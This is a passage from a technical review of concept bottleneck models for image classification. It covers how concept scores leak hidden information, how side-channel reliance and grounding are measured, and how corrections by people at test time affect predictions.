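To calculate them, a developer needs test images with concept labels and an estimate of each mutual information value. The results show which concepts and pairs of concepts leak information, which helps the developer decide what to fix.

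CTL can miss leakage because it compares totals. If the score for "break" keeps only half of the 1 bit that the true concept provides and adds half a bit about something else, its CTL is zero. CTL can also miss leakage because it examines each concept separately. Suppose one hidden yes-or-no signal slightly changes the "break" score, another slightly changes the "swelling" score, and the label depends on whether the two signals match. Each score alone may then contain no extra information about the label, even though the two together determine it.

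Considering all the scores together avoids both problems. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores provide about the label once the true concepts are known:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C).$$

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula. The procedure is as follows:

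1. Train a classifier to predict the label from the true concepts.
2. Train another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores.
3. Calibrate both, so that their probabilities match how often they are right.
4. Subtract the second classifier's average log loss on test data from the first's.

For the fractures, the true concept leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty and the score removes them, so the leakage is again 0.5 bits.

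Makonnen and colleagues tested this method on artificial data in which they controlled how much information leaked. They varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000, used 50 or 200 concepts, and compared three types of classifier. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, most reliably with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be, because a classifier's log loss is at least as high as the true uncertainty, and how much higher depends on the classifier. The method underestimates leakage if the classifier with more inputs overfits, and overestimates it if the classifier with only the concepts is too simple. A developer should therefore try several types of classifier and repeat the estimate before trusting a small value.

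The measure cannot detect leakage on CUB, the most widely used benchmark, when the full set of class-level labels is used. Those labels determine the species, so the measured leakage must be zero, whatever the scores contain. A CBM could recognise the species directly, then output the concepts it has learned for that species, and the measured leakage would still be zero. To use this measure on birds, a developer needs instance-level labels or an incomplete set of concepts.

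Impurity scores measure leakage between concepts. The simplest procedure, used by Mahinpei and colleagues, is to predict each true concept from every other concept's score. If the concepts are independent, the AUC should be about 0.5. Real concepts are usually related, so a fair test has to measure how well the true concepts predict each other and count only predictability beyond that level. The oracle score (OIS) makes this kind of adjustment. But a test that covers only the listed concepts can't directly detect a missing one. The fracture example has only one concept, so an impurity score has nothing to compare.

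All these measures show what information the scores contain. To find out whether the label predictor uses it, we have to change the scores and observe the predictions. A direct test is to replace each score with 0 or 1 and refit the label predictor. A large drop in accuracy suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because rounding also removes legitimate differences in confidence, such as that between a clear break and a doubtful one.

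### Measuring reliance on a side channel

For a side channel, a developer needs to know whether the concept list is missing information and whether the model relies on the channel to make its predictions. Havasi and colleagues address the missing information with a completeness score,

$$\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)},$$

the share of the available information about the label that the concepts provide. For the fractures it is 1/1.5 = 0.67, assuming that the image settles the diagnosis. To estimate it, they train a small network to guess the side channel's content from the concepts alone. They then compare the label predictions based on these guesses with predictions based on the channel's real content.

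A model can have a completeness score of 1 without using its concepts. Debot and Marra describe a linear label predictor that gives every concept a weight of zero and relies on a single unnamed neuron. If that neuron contains only information that is also in the concepts, the score is 1, but the user can't see how any concept affects the answer.

Their alternative, the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), is the share of predictions that stay the same in the test mentioned earlier, where the channel has the same content for every image:

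$$\mathrm{SIS}=P\big(y_x=\bar y_x\big).$$

Here $y_x$ is the usual prediction for image $x$, and $\bar y_x$ is the prediction with the side channel disabled. The developer can disable a channel of continuous numbers by replacing its values with their average over the training images. The score needs no concept labels and is easy to interpret. It also has a margin of error, which Debot and Marra understate. They give ±2 percentage points at 95% confidence for 1,000 test images, but their formula gives ±4.3. A margin of ±2 points would require about 4,600 images.

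Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the concepts were enough to solve the task. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits themselves as the concepts. Models with flexible label predictors could have solved this from the concepts alone, but they still relied heavily on the side channel. Debot and Marra then added a loss that penalises differences between predictions made with and without the channel's content. With this loss, the flexible models reached high accuracy while relying little on the channel. Models with linear label predictors could be accurate or independent of the channel, but not both, because the task was too complex for a linear layer.

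The loss can have little effect on accuracy when the concepts are informative. On CelebA, where the tasks were to predict whether a face is male, young and attractive, the most accurate models with a linear label predictor reached 84.94% accuracy without the loss and 84.75% with it. For "young", the largest weights in the label predictor shifted from unnamed neurons to concepts such as gray hair.

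SIS does not detect leakage within the concept scores, so Debot and Marra used hard concepts to limit it. SIS can also be high for a model that makes little use of its concepts. If 90% of the images belong to one class and the model predicts that class whenever the channel is disabled, about 90% of its predictions may stay the same. A developer should therefore also report the accuracy for each class with the channel disabled.

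### Why predicting a concept well is not enough

The usual concept loss measures whether each score contains information about its concept, but not what else the score contains. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) use two terms from statistics to explain the problem. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about it, and minimal if it retains nothing else. Training a score to predict "break" brings it closer to being sufficient but doesn't make it minimal. In principle, one real number could encode the whole image in its decimal places and still be above zero exactly when the bone is broken.

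Their minimal CBM adds a term that penalises $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information that the representation $Z_j$ of concept $j$ contains about the image beyond the concept itself. For yes-or-no concepts, this amounts to a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\gamma\,\big(f_j(x)-t_j\big)^2,\qquad t_j=\begin{cases}3&\text{if the concept is present}\\-3&\text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the encoder's output, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty (constant factors are left out). If the outputs are logits, the fracture scores of 0.95 and 0.70 correspond to 2.94 and 0.85. Their squared distances from the target of 3 are 0.004 and 4.6, so the penalty pushes the outputs for spiral fractures towards the same value as those for transverse ones. The model also adds random noise to each output, with a standard deviation of 1, which makes small differences hard for the label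 predictor to use.

Almudévar and colleagues measured hidden information using factors that were not on the concept list. They calculated how much the model's representation reduced uncertainty about these factors once the true concepts were known. In MPI3D, which contains images of objects on a robotic arm, the label was the object's shape, and the hidden factor was a horizontal position that helped to predict the shape. The concepts were 64 of 143 attributes on CIFAR-10 and came from 12 of 27 attribute groups on CUB, with the remaining attributes as hidden factors. In each cell below, the first number is the share of uncertainty removed and the second is label accuracy.

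| | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% / 100.0% | 19.8% / 72.1% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% / 100.0% | 27.2% / 73.1% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2% / 24.2% | 18.2% / 68.9% | 3.9% / 75.5% |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.3% / 24.2% | 18.3% / 62.3% | 3.6% / 73.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% / 92.7% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
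| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 6.7% / 46.0% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 2.8% / 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% / 24.9% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the CBM was almost perfectly accurate, but the minimal CBM's accuracy fell to 24.9% once the penalty had removed the hidden information. Most of the CBM's accuracy must therefore have come from leakage. Concept accuracy did not reveal this leakage, since every model predicted the concepts perfectly.

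A small amount of leakage can be enough to determine the label. On Shapes3D, the dataset of computer-drawn objects, the minimal CBM with a weak penalty had 100% accuracy, even though its representation removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the hidden factors. When a stronger penalty reduced this share to 0.2%, accuracy fell to 32.2%. A leakage score close to zero therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to interpret.

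The penalty did much less on CIFAR-10, where even the strong version removed hardly any hidden information. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal remains difficult for datasets with highly varied images. The form of the penalty may also contribute. If a concept is present with probability $p$ given the image, the output that minimises the average penalty is $3p-3(1-p)=3(2p-1)$. This is 2.4 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.94 for 0.99. The output therefore still reflects the model's confidence, which is the kind of information that leaked in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment. Concept accuracy was only about 85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% on MPI3D and Shapes3D, so the outputs had much more uncertainty to encode.

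The low figures for birds are also less reassuring than they look. If the concept labels are assigned by species, the 12 listed groups probably identify most species, and therefore the attributes in the other 15 groups. That leaves little uncertainty for any representation to remove, and even the ordinary network removed only 3.8%.

### What the remedies cost

The autoregressive and stochastic CBMs in the table use hard scores, which block the most direct route for leakage. On MPI3D, their internal representations contained about as much hidden information as the CBM's, but their label accuracy was only 24.2%, so almost none of that information reached the label. A high leakage value measured before rounding therefore doesn't show that the prediction uses hidden information.

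On CIFAR-10, the autoregressive model was 4.9 points less accurate than the CBM, and the stochastic model was 11.5 points less accurate. On CUB, the differences were 2.1 and 4.1 points. Park's comparison of soft and hard scores on three image datasets, described earlier, showed smaller losses. The size of the loss depends on how much of the soft model's accuracy came from leakage and how much legitimate information about confidence is lost in rounding. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two causes. Modelling the dependencies between concepts, as the autoregressive CBM does, can recover some of the loss while still giving the label predictor only concept values.

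Hard scores can still leak information if there are many of them. Ten yes-or-no values have 1,024 possible combinations, which may be enough to roughly locate an image among the others even if none of the concepts is relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns about leakage through irrelevant concepts. A developer who uses hard scores therefore needs the random-concept control from the previous section.

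The minimal CBM lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up. With a strong penalty, it was 3.3 points less accurate than the CBM on CIFAR-10, a smaller drop than either hard model had. But it left nearly all the hidden information in place, and its label predictor receives continuous values that can carry it. On CUB, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, the same drop as the stochastic CBM had.

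Moreau and colleagues' model, f-CBM, directly penalises leakage about the label. It takes images and text together, and its training loss includes $\big(\Delta_i/H(Y)\big)^2$, where $\Delta_i$ is the same difference in information as in CTL.

To estimate the information, the model places a narrow bell curve at each score and adds the curves up to get a smooth distribution. Sorting scores into bins wouldn't work, because training depends on how a small change in each score would affect this loss. The model then compares the distribution for each class with the distribution for all classes. Because the loss squares the difference in information between the score and the true concept, it also penalises a score that carries less information about the label than the true concept does.

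The model's label predictor is also more flexible. It passes each concept score through its own learned curve before adding the contributions. The curves can level off at high scores, and people can still inspect them one by one. A label predictor that is too simple tends to make the encoder put extra information into the scores, so the more flexible predictor should reduce leakage by itself.

Moreau and colleagues tested these changes on news articles about sports, music, food and technology, each with a picture. Adding the leakage loss reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The more flexible label predictor reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 with almost no change in accuracy. Each figure is an average over models with and without the other change. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and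 technology, although the concept should be equally irrelevant to all three. These differences nearly disappeared later.

The loss in accuracy was small on this task, but it may be larger on harder ones. The task had 195 concepts for only four classes, so the concepts probably contained nearly everything the label predictor needed. On 15 bird species, f-CBM reached 79.3% accuracy with the smaller version of CLIP, compared with 66.2% for an independently trained CBM and 91.3% for a network without a bottleneck. Its CTL was 0.026, slightly below the independent model's 0.032. With the larger CLIP, f-CBM leaked more than the independent model, with a CTL of 0.045 compared with 0.025. The bird test was unusual because the model received text descriptions generated from each bird's attributes, so it could get many of the concepts from the text instead of recognising them in the photograph.

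The leakage loss also depends on the values treated as the true concepts, which for the news articles were similarity scores from CLIP and a text model, not human labels. If those scores already contain unrelated information about the topic, f-CBM can reproduce it without penalty. The loss also treats each concept separately, so, like CTL, it can't detect information that only a combination of scores reveals. Leakage between concepts did fall in the experiments, but developers who use this loss should check the result with a measure computed from all the scores together. Removing all leakage may not be necessary, since Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the evidence that it makes models less interpretable is often inconclusive.

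## Checking what a concept score responds to in the image

A concept score can be accurate and free of leakage and still depend on the wrong part of the image. Suppose that in a training set almost every broken wrist is in a plaster cast and almost no healthy one is. A concept encoder can then predict "break" by detecting the cast. Its scores contain little information beyond the true concept, so the leakage tests find almost nothing, and rounding the scores to 0 or 1 doesn't help. But the model will miss a fresh fracture that isn't in a cast yet, and a radiologist who sees a break score of 0.95 will wrongly assume that the model detected the fracture itself.

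A score is grounded if it depends on the visual evidence a person would use for that concept. Researchers test this by finding which pixels influence the score, or by removing the evidence and checking whether the score falls.

### Saliency maps of knees and birds

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee X-rays and bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. They first trained knee models with only one concept each and compared them with an oracle that predicts severity from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, while independently trained models had errors close to the oracle's. A joint model's score for a single sign of osteoarthritis therefore contained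 much of the model's information about the whole knee.

To find out where in the image the scores came from, they made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on a score. The simplest map uses the gradient, meaning how much the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. This can miss decisive pixels, because a score close to 1 hardly responds to small changes. Integrated gradients reduces the problem by starting from a baseline image $x'$, such as random noise, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image $x$. The value for pixel $i$ and concept score $g_j$ is

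$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Independent training didn't prevent this, even though it had kept the one-concept knee models close to the oracle. But the evidence is a few example photographs, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

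### Comparing the peak with marked body parts

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how often a concept score responds to the correct part of the image. CUB includes the positions of 15 body parts in its photographs. For each concept that belongs to a part, the researchers made a map with Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to find the positions in the network's last feature map that raise the score most. They placed a 90 × 90 pixel box around the map's peak and counted a hit if the marked part lay inside. The concept trustworthiness score is the percentage of hits, averaged over concepts.

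| | Five convolutional backbones | Three vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 |
| Hard CBM | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 |

The box covers 16% of an image 224 pixels wide, so a randomly placed peak would score about 16 for a part well inside the frame. The transformers score no better. Their concept scores may still depend on the right parts, because a transformer mixes information between positions, and a feature at the belly may contain information about the head.

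Removing the part from the image is a more direct test. In one of Huang and colleagues' photographs, the peak for "grey forehead" lay on the bird's underside. When they removed the head, the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

### Changing the picture and watching the score

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) systematically tests whether a concept's score depends only on the concept's own region of the image. In the harshest test, an algorithm searches for the changes outside that region that move the score most. The test used drawings of squares and triangles in which the shape at one position gave no information about the others, so encoders could not learn to predict one shape from another. Concept encoders with seven layers were perfectly accurate, yet the search moved their scores by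 more than 0.9 on average. The scores of shallower encoders moved less, even when the number of parameters was the same.

Searches of this kind find weaknesses in most neural networks, so the result shows what can change a score and not what usually does. When the researchers simply covered shapes in the drawings, the ordinary CBM behaved almost ideally. Covering the relevant shape changed its scores by 0.500 on average, and covering another shape changed them by 0.052. (A change of 0.5 is what one would expect, since hiding a square should lower "square" from 1 to 0 and leave "triangle" at 0.)

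The same test gave a very different result on photographs. The table shows the average change in a concept's score for CUB and for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| | CUB, own part covered | CUB, another part covered | COCO, own object covered | COCO, another object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
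| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The averages include absent concepts, whose scores can't fall much, so even a well-grounded model would have modest averages. Comparing the effect of covering an object's own region with that of covering another region is more informative. For birds there is practically no difference, as covering the tail changes the "tail colour" score no more than covering some other part.

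Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs, partly because the search changed their scores less. Stability under irrelevant changes is useful only if the scores still respond to relevant ones. The masking results don't support the recommendation. On the drawings, covering the relevant shape changed a CEM's scores by 0.380 and covering another shape changed them by 0.355, so the CEM was far less selective than the ordinary CBM.

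Correlated concepts may explain the results on birds. If 95% of the birds with a white breast also have a white tail, and few other birds do, an encoder can predict the tail well from the breast alone. Raman and colleagues therefore also recommend training data with many combinations of concepts. When they trained on more of the available combinations, scores varied less among images with the same true concept value, both in the drawings and in the two sets of photographs.

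Training on labels from an object detector doesn't solve the problem. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the part of the bird that a concept describes. The label-free CBM's scores kept 87% of their value, and VLG-CBM's kept 90%. They didn't black out an unrelated area as a control, so even the small drop may come from the black patch itself.

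### Do better labels lead to the right pixels?

Class-level labels do little to train an encoder to distinguish concepts that always occur together. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested whether labelling each image separately would help. They made pictures of three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the poker hand as the class label. Every labelled card was visible, so the concept labels contained no errors.

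When each image had its own labels and the combinations of cards varied, 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. For an ordinary network, the share was only 30–40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give. In a class-level version, each hand always consisted of the same three cards. The CBM predicted 99.99% of the concepts correctly, but for most of them it relied on the wrong pixels. For instance, the two and four of hearts appeared only together, so the model could not learn from the training data which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its score did depend on the right card.

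Results on chest X-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues trained models on CheXpert, a public collection whose training labels came from software that read radiology reports, and compared the models' saliency maps with areas outlined by radiologists. Models trained on class-level labels used nearly the same pixels for every finding, while models trained on labels for each image had a distinct map for each finding. But no finding had more than about 40% of its positive relevance inside the outlined area. Training on labels for each image gave better results for some findings, such as consolidation, and worse results for others, such as lung opacity. The class-level training sets also had at most 45,000 images instead of 224,000, so the type of label wasn't the only difference.

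### How much of the accuracy on birds the concepts explain

The October 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues combines tests of grounding with tests of hidden information to find out where accuracy on CUB comes from. It starts from the mismatch mentioned earlier between class-level and per-image labels, which agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. This is weak agreement, because a worker who never marked any concept would agree with the class-level labels almost as often. Keeping only the annotations that workers were most sure of raised agreement to just 84%.

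An encoder that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore be about 82% accurate against class-level labels. The CBM and CEM in the audit reached about 95%. Part of the difference may come from workers' mistakes, and the rest from the models recognising the species.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts alone identify a species by training three types of classifier on the true per-image labels of the 112 concepts, without any images. The best, a small neural network, identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while published CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70%. The researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference rather than an upper limit, because a single worker labelled each photograph and a yes-or-no label can't record shades of colour or degrees of curvature.

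To see whether a model's predictions depend on more than its concept scores, they froze each model and trained a linear probe to predict the species from the scores. If the model is more accurate than the probe, it may be using information that the scores don't contain. For the CEM, they trained another probe on its concept vectors.

| Species accuracy | CEM, class-level labels | CBM, class-level labels | CEM, per-image labels | CBM, per-image labels |
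|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 76.9% | 72.6% | 67.5% | 58.2% |
| Probe on concept scores | 69.7% | 69.0% | 52.2% | 57.2% |
| Probe on rounded scores | 69.5% | 68.5% | 38.8% | 52.1% |
| Probe on concept vectors | 75.0% | – | 68.6% | – |

The CEM's accuracy is higher than its concept scores alone can support, by 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with per-image labels. The probe on its vectors recovers most or all of the difference, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors, where a user can't read it.

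Part of the smaller gap may come from the method, because an ordinary CBM has no such vectors and still has a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues note that the CBM's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the model, while the probe was trained afterwards. This difference can't account for the 15.3-point gap, because the CBM's gap is only 1.0 point with per-image labels.

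Scores can be ungrounded even when the gap is small. With per-image labels, the CBM's rounded scores identify 52.1% of the species, well above the 37.5% that the true concepts can identify. Some of the information about species in the scores must therefore have come from elsewhere in the image.

### How species information enters the scores

To find the source, Saralajew and colleagues built a model whose parts they could change one at a time. At each position $(u,v)$ of the feature map, it computes a vector $z_i(u,v)$ for concept $i$ and compares it with a learned concept direction $p_i$. The concept score is the highest cosine over all positions:

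$$s_i(x)=\max_{u,v}\;\cos\big(z_i(u,v),\,p_i\big).$$

The experiments varied the receptive field, which is the part of the image a single feature can depend on. In a ResNet50, it covers most or all of the image. BagNet, a related network, limits it to a small square, such as 33 × 33 pixels, or about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. In every version, a linear probe predicted the species from the frozen scores alone. All the versions below used class-level labels.

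| Receptive field | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet50's scores thus comes from combining evidence across the image. With patches of 33 pixels, the scores predict species about as accurately as the true concepts do. The further drop to 16% with patches of nine pixels is harder to interpret, because a patch that small can't show the shape of a bill. The scores therefore lose legitimate evidence along with the shortcuts, and concept accuracy falls below what a model would get by always answering "absent".

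The last row shows that joint training, which adds a loss for wrong species, made the scores better at predicting species but worse at detecting the concepts. Species accuracy rose by 12 points, while concept accuracy fell by almost 20.

Two other design choices gave less clear results. Sharing one vector among all the concepts, instead of computing one for each, made both concepts and species harder to predict. This may be particular to cosine scores, since one vector can't point in many directions at once. In a separate experiment with an ordinary CBM, feature vectors with larger magnitudes pushed many concept scores close to their limits at once. Using only cosines removed this effect and hardly changed concept accuracy, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, so the magnitude had evidently helped to identify the species.

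The researchers note that they didn't test every combination of these choices, and that replacing a ResNet50 with a BagNet may change more than the receptive field. The table therefore shows likely routes for species information, but not exactly how much each contributes.

### The head stands in for the wing and tail

Locating the evidence in a BagNet doesn't require a saliency map, because the highest cosine similarity comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues used a BagNet with 33-pixel patches and counted how often the centre of this patch lay within about 34 pixels of the marked body part.

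| Part the concept describes | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the scores for wing and tail concepts depended mostly on the head. A bird's head is especially distinctive, and recognising the species is enough to predict all its class-level labels. Per-image labels weakened this shortcut but didn't remove it. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so even the better result for tails is no higher than a random point might score. The test covers only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose part was visible, so it leaves out false alarms.

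The final experiment also works for models without a local receptive field. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept describes and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drops from blurring a random area and an unrelated part. They tested the CEM and the 33-pixel model, both trained on class-level labels.

| Average drop in the concept score | CEM | 33-pixel model |
|---|---|---|
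| Relevant part blurred | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Random area blurred | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| Unrelated part blurred | 0.031 | 0.284 |

The two models' scores are on different scales, so we can't conclude that the 33-pixel model is 13 times as responsive. Its scores are cosines, which run from −1 to 1, while the CEM's are probabilities from 0 to 1. The same change in a logit also changes the probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1. If a logit falls from 5 to 3, the probability drops by only 0.04, but if it falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops by 0.46. A confident model's probability can therefore drop only slightly even when the evidence for a concept has weakened a good deal. The two models also used different backbones and cropping methods, and were tested on different image–concept pairs.

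Rows for the same model can be compared with each other. For the CEM, blurring the relevant part had almost the same effect on the concept scores as blurring an unrelated one. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user would see almost no sign of this in the concept scores. The 33-pixel model responded more to blurring the relevant part than to the controls, but mainly for concepts about the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

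All of this concerns one dataset, and Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly. They argue that if the label predictor has learned to treat the "curved beak" score as evidence of the species, a person's correction to that score after inspecting the beak will have an unpredictable effect.

### Remedies and what they cost

Collecting per-image labels is the most laborious remedy. With these labels, the 33-pixel model located head concepts only 1.3 times as often as body concepts, compared with 4.4 times under class-level labels. They also lowered species accuracy by 9.4 points for the CEM and 14.4 for the CBM, although CUB's noisy per-image labels probably account for some of that drop. Local features reduce accuracy even more, from 72% to 43% in the audit, and don't ensure that a score depends on the right patch.

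Huang and colleagues' model predicts concepts using part prototypes, which are learned vectors meant to represent pieces of an object, such as a striped wing. It compares 2,000 prototypes with every position in the feature map and predicts the concepts from each prototype's best match. Additional losses keep the feature map aligned with the picture and encourage the model to use the same place for concepts about the same part. The developer has to specify which concepts are about the same part but doesn't have to mark where they are. In their experiments, the trustworthiness score rose to between 62.8 and 70.5 for convolutional backbones and between 42.4 and 47.2 for transformers, and species accuracy was 1.4 to 3.1 points higher than the CBM's.

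The improvement may not carry over to other backbones. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (November 2026) tested the same method on CUB with a large CLIP transformer, and the method scored 27.6, compared with 56.2 for a sequentially trained CBM. Jeon and colleagues avoid manual labels by using CLIP to guide their prototypes. Their scores still kept 79% of their value after the part was blacked out, and the researchers acknowledge that the model inherits CLIP's biases and its weakness on fine details.

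The strongest results come from training on images in which the concepts' regions are marked. The EA-CBM model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* computes a map for each concept and averages it to get the concept's score. Its losses raise the map's values inside the marked region and lower them outside. Another loss requires the score to fall more when the marked region is blurred than when a different region of similar size is blurred. Once trained, the model needs only the image, without marked regions.

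EA-CBM had trustworthiness scores between 83.2 and 99.9 on six datasets, and on each it scored at least 8.6 points higher than the best of 12 other CBMs. With concept labels and regions for 5% of the training images, it still beat all 12, and its label accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully trained version. Without the region losses, its trustworthiness score on CUB fell from 98.4 to 17.8, while species accuracy and concept quality hardly changed.

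The trustworthiness score is a lenient standard because the 90-pixel box accepts peaks near the region as well as inside it, and a peak in the right place doesn't guarantee that the concept score depends on that place. Training without the blurring loss left the trustworthiness score almost unchanged, but the average drop in concept score after removing a region was at most 0.84 standard deviations, compared with up to 3.26 with the loss. A concept score can also depend on the right part and still be wrong about it. EA-CBM had the best mean average precision for concepts of all the models tested on CUB, but it was only 32.1%. This metric measures how well the scores rank images with a concept above those without it.

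### The order in which to run the tests

The cheapest tests come first, since they can show that the later ones aren't worth running yet.

1. Check the labels before training. Compare them with what is visible in a sample of images, and look for concepts that always occur together, because no model can learn to separate those. Then train a classifier on the true concept labels alone to get a reference for label accuracy.
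2. Train a probe on the frozen concept scores and compare it with the model's own accuracy. If the gap is large, the prediction depends on something a user can't read, and well-grounded scores won't make up for that.
3. Locate the evidence for each concept in test images, using more than one saliency method if the features aren't local. Compare the peaks with marked parts and with randomly placed points, and report each part separately, since a good average can hide a model that relies on heads.
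4. Blur the relevant part, then a random area and an unrelated part of the same size in the same images. Use only concepts that are present. Measure the changes in logits or in standard deviations of the score, and compare them within each model.
5. Collect real images in which the usual association fails, such as broken wrists without a cast and healthy wrists in one. Blurred images look unlike anything in the training data, so a score may change for that reason alone, and these photographs avoid the problem.

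## Correcting concepts when the model is in use

A radiologist who corrects a concept score expects the diagnosis to improve. The tests described so far can't establish that it will, because the correction gives the label predictor a value that the concept encoder didn't produce.

### Entering the correct value

With probabilities, the person enters 1 or 0, but with logits the developer has to choose the values. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits over the training images for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". This can fail for rare concepts, such as those of their bird concepts that apply to only 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. The 95th percentile then lies near the border between images with the concept and images without it, so a correction to "present" may enter a value that only weakly indicates the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga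 uses fixed logits of 5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007.

Some models built on CLIP-style features have concept scores without a fixed range. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) corrects these scores by adding a positive offset for every concept that is present and then rescaling all the scores.

When a user corrects a concept, a CEM switches to the present or absent vector for that image, while ProbCBM substitutes one of its fixed anchors. *Measuring What Matters* points out that training fits these anchors to the model's own concept detector, so if the detector can't recognise a concept, that concept's present and absent anchors end up nearly identical. Correcting the concept then changes almost nothing, even though the model needs the correction.

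Related concepts should be corrected together. A person who sees a black wing can determine all of CUB's wing-colour concepts at once, so Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups, setting "black wing" to present and the other wing colours to absent. If a part wasn't visible in the photograph, they set its concepts to absent.

### What corrections achieved

Koh and colleagues simulated a person's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the recorded labels. For knee X-rays, they corrected concepts in the same order for every image, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Since a single radiologist had supplied most of the concept labels, they suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone,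 but they didn't test this with people.

The independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, although it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. When Koh and colleagues lowered the weight on the concept loss from 1 to 0.01 in joint training, the knee model's scores matched the concepts less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

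On birds, corrections also improved accuracy substantially, but only after several groups of concepts had been corrected. The groups were chosen in random order, so many were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Independently trained models again benefited most, and a joint model that passed probabilities to the label predictor benefited more than one that passed logits. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the experiment assumes that people never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. The corrections came from class-level labels, so they also supplied information about the species that a person looking at the photograph might not have.

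Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the experiment with CEMs, correcting concepts in random order. On CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete, the CEM gained far more from corrections than ordinary CBMs did, regardless of how the CBMs were trained. On CUB, with the full concept set, independently and jointly trained soft CBMs tended to gain more than the CEM. Corrections had little effect on the side-channel model on either dataset. They also had less effect on a CEM trained without RandInt, which makes random corrections during training.

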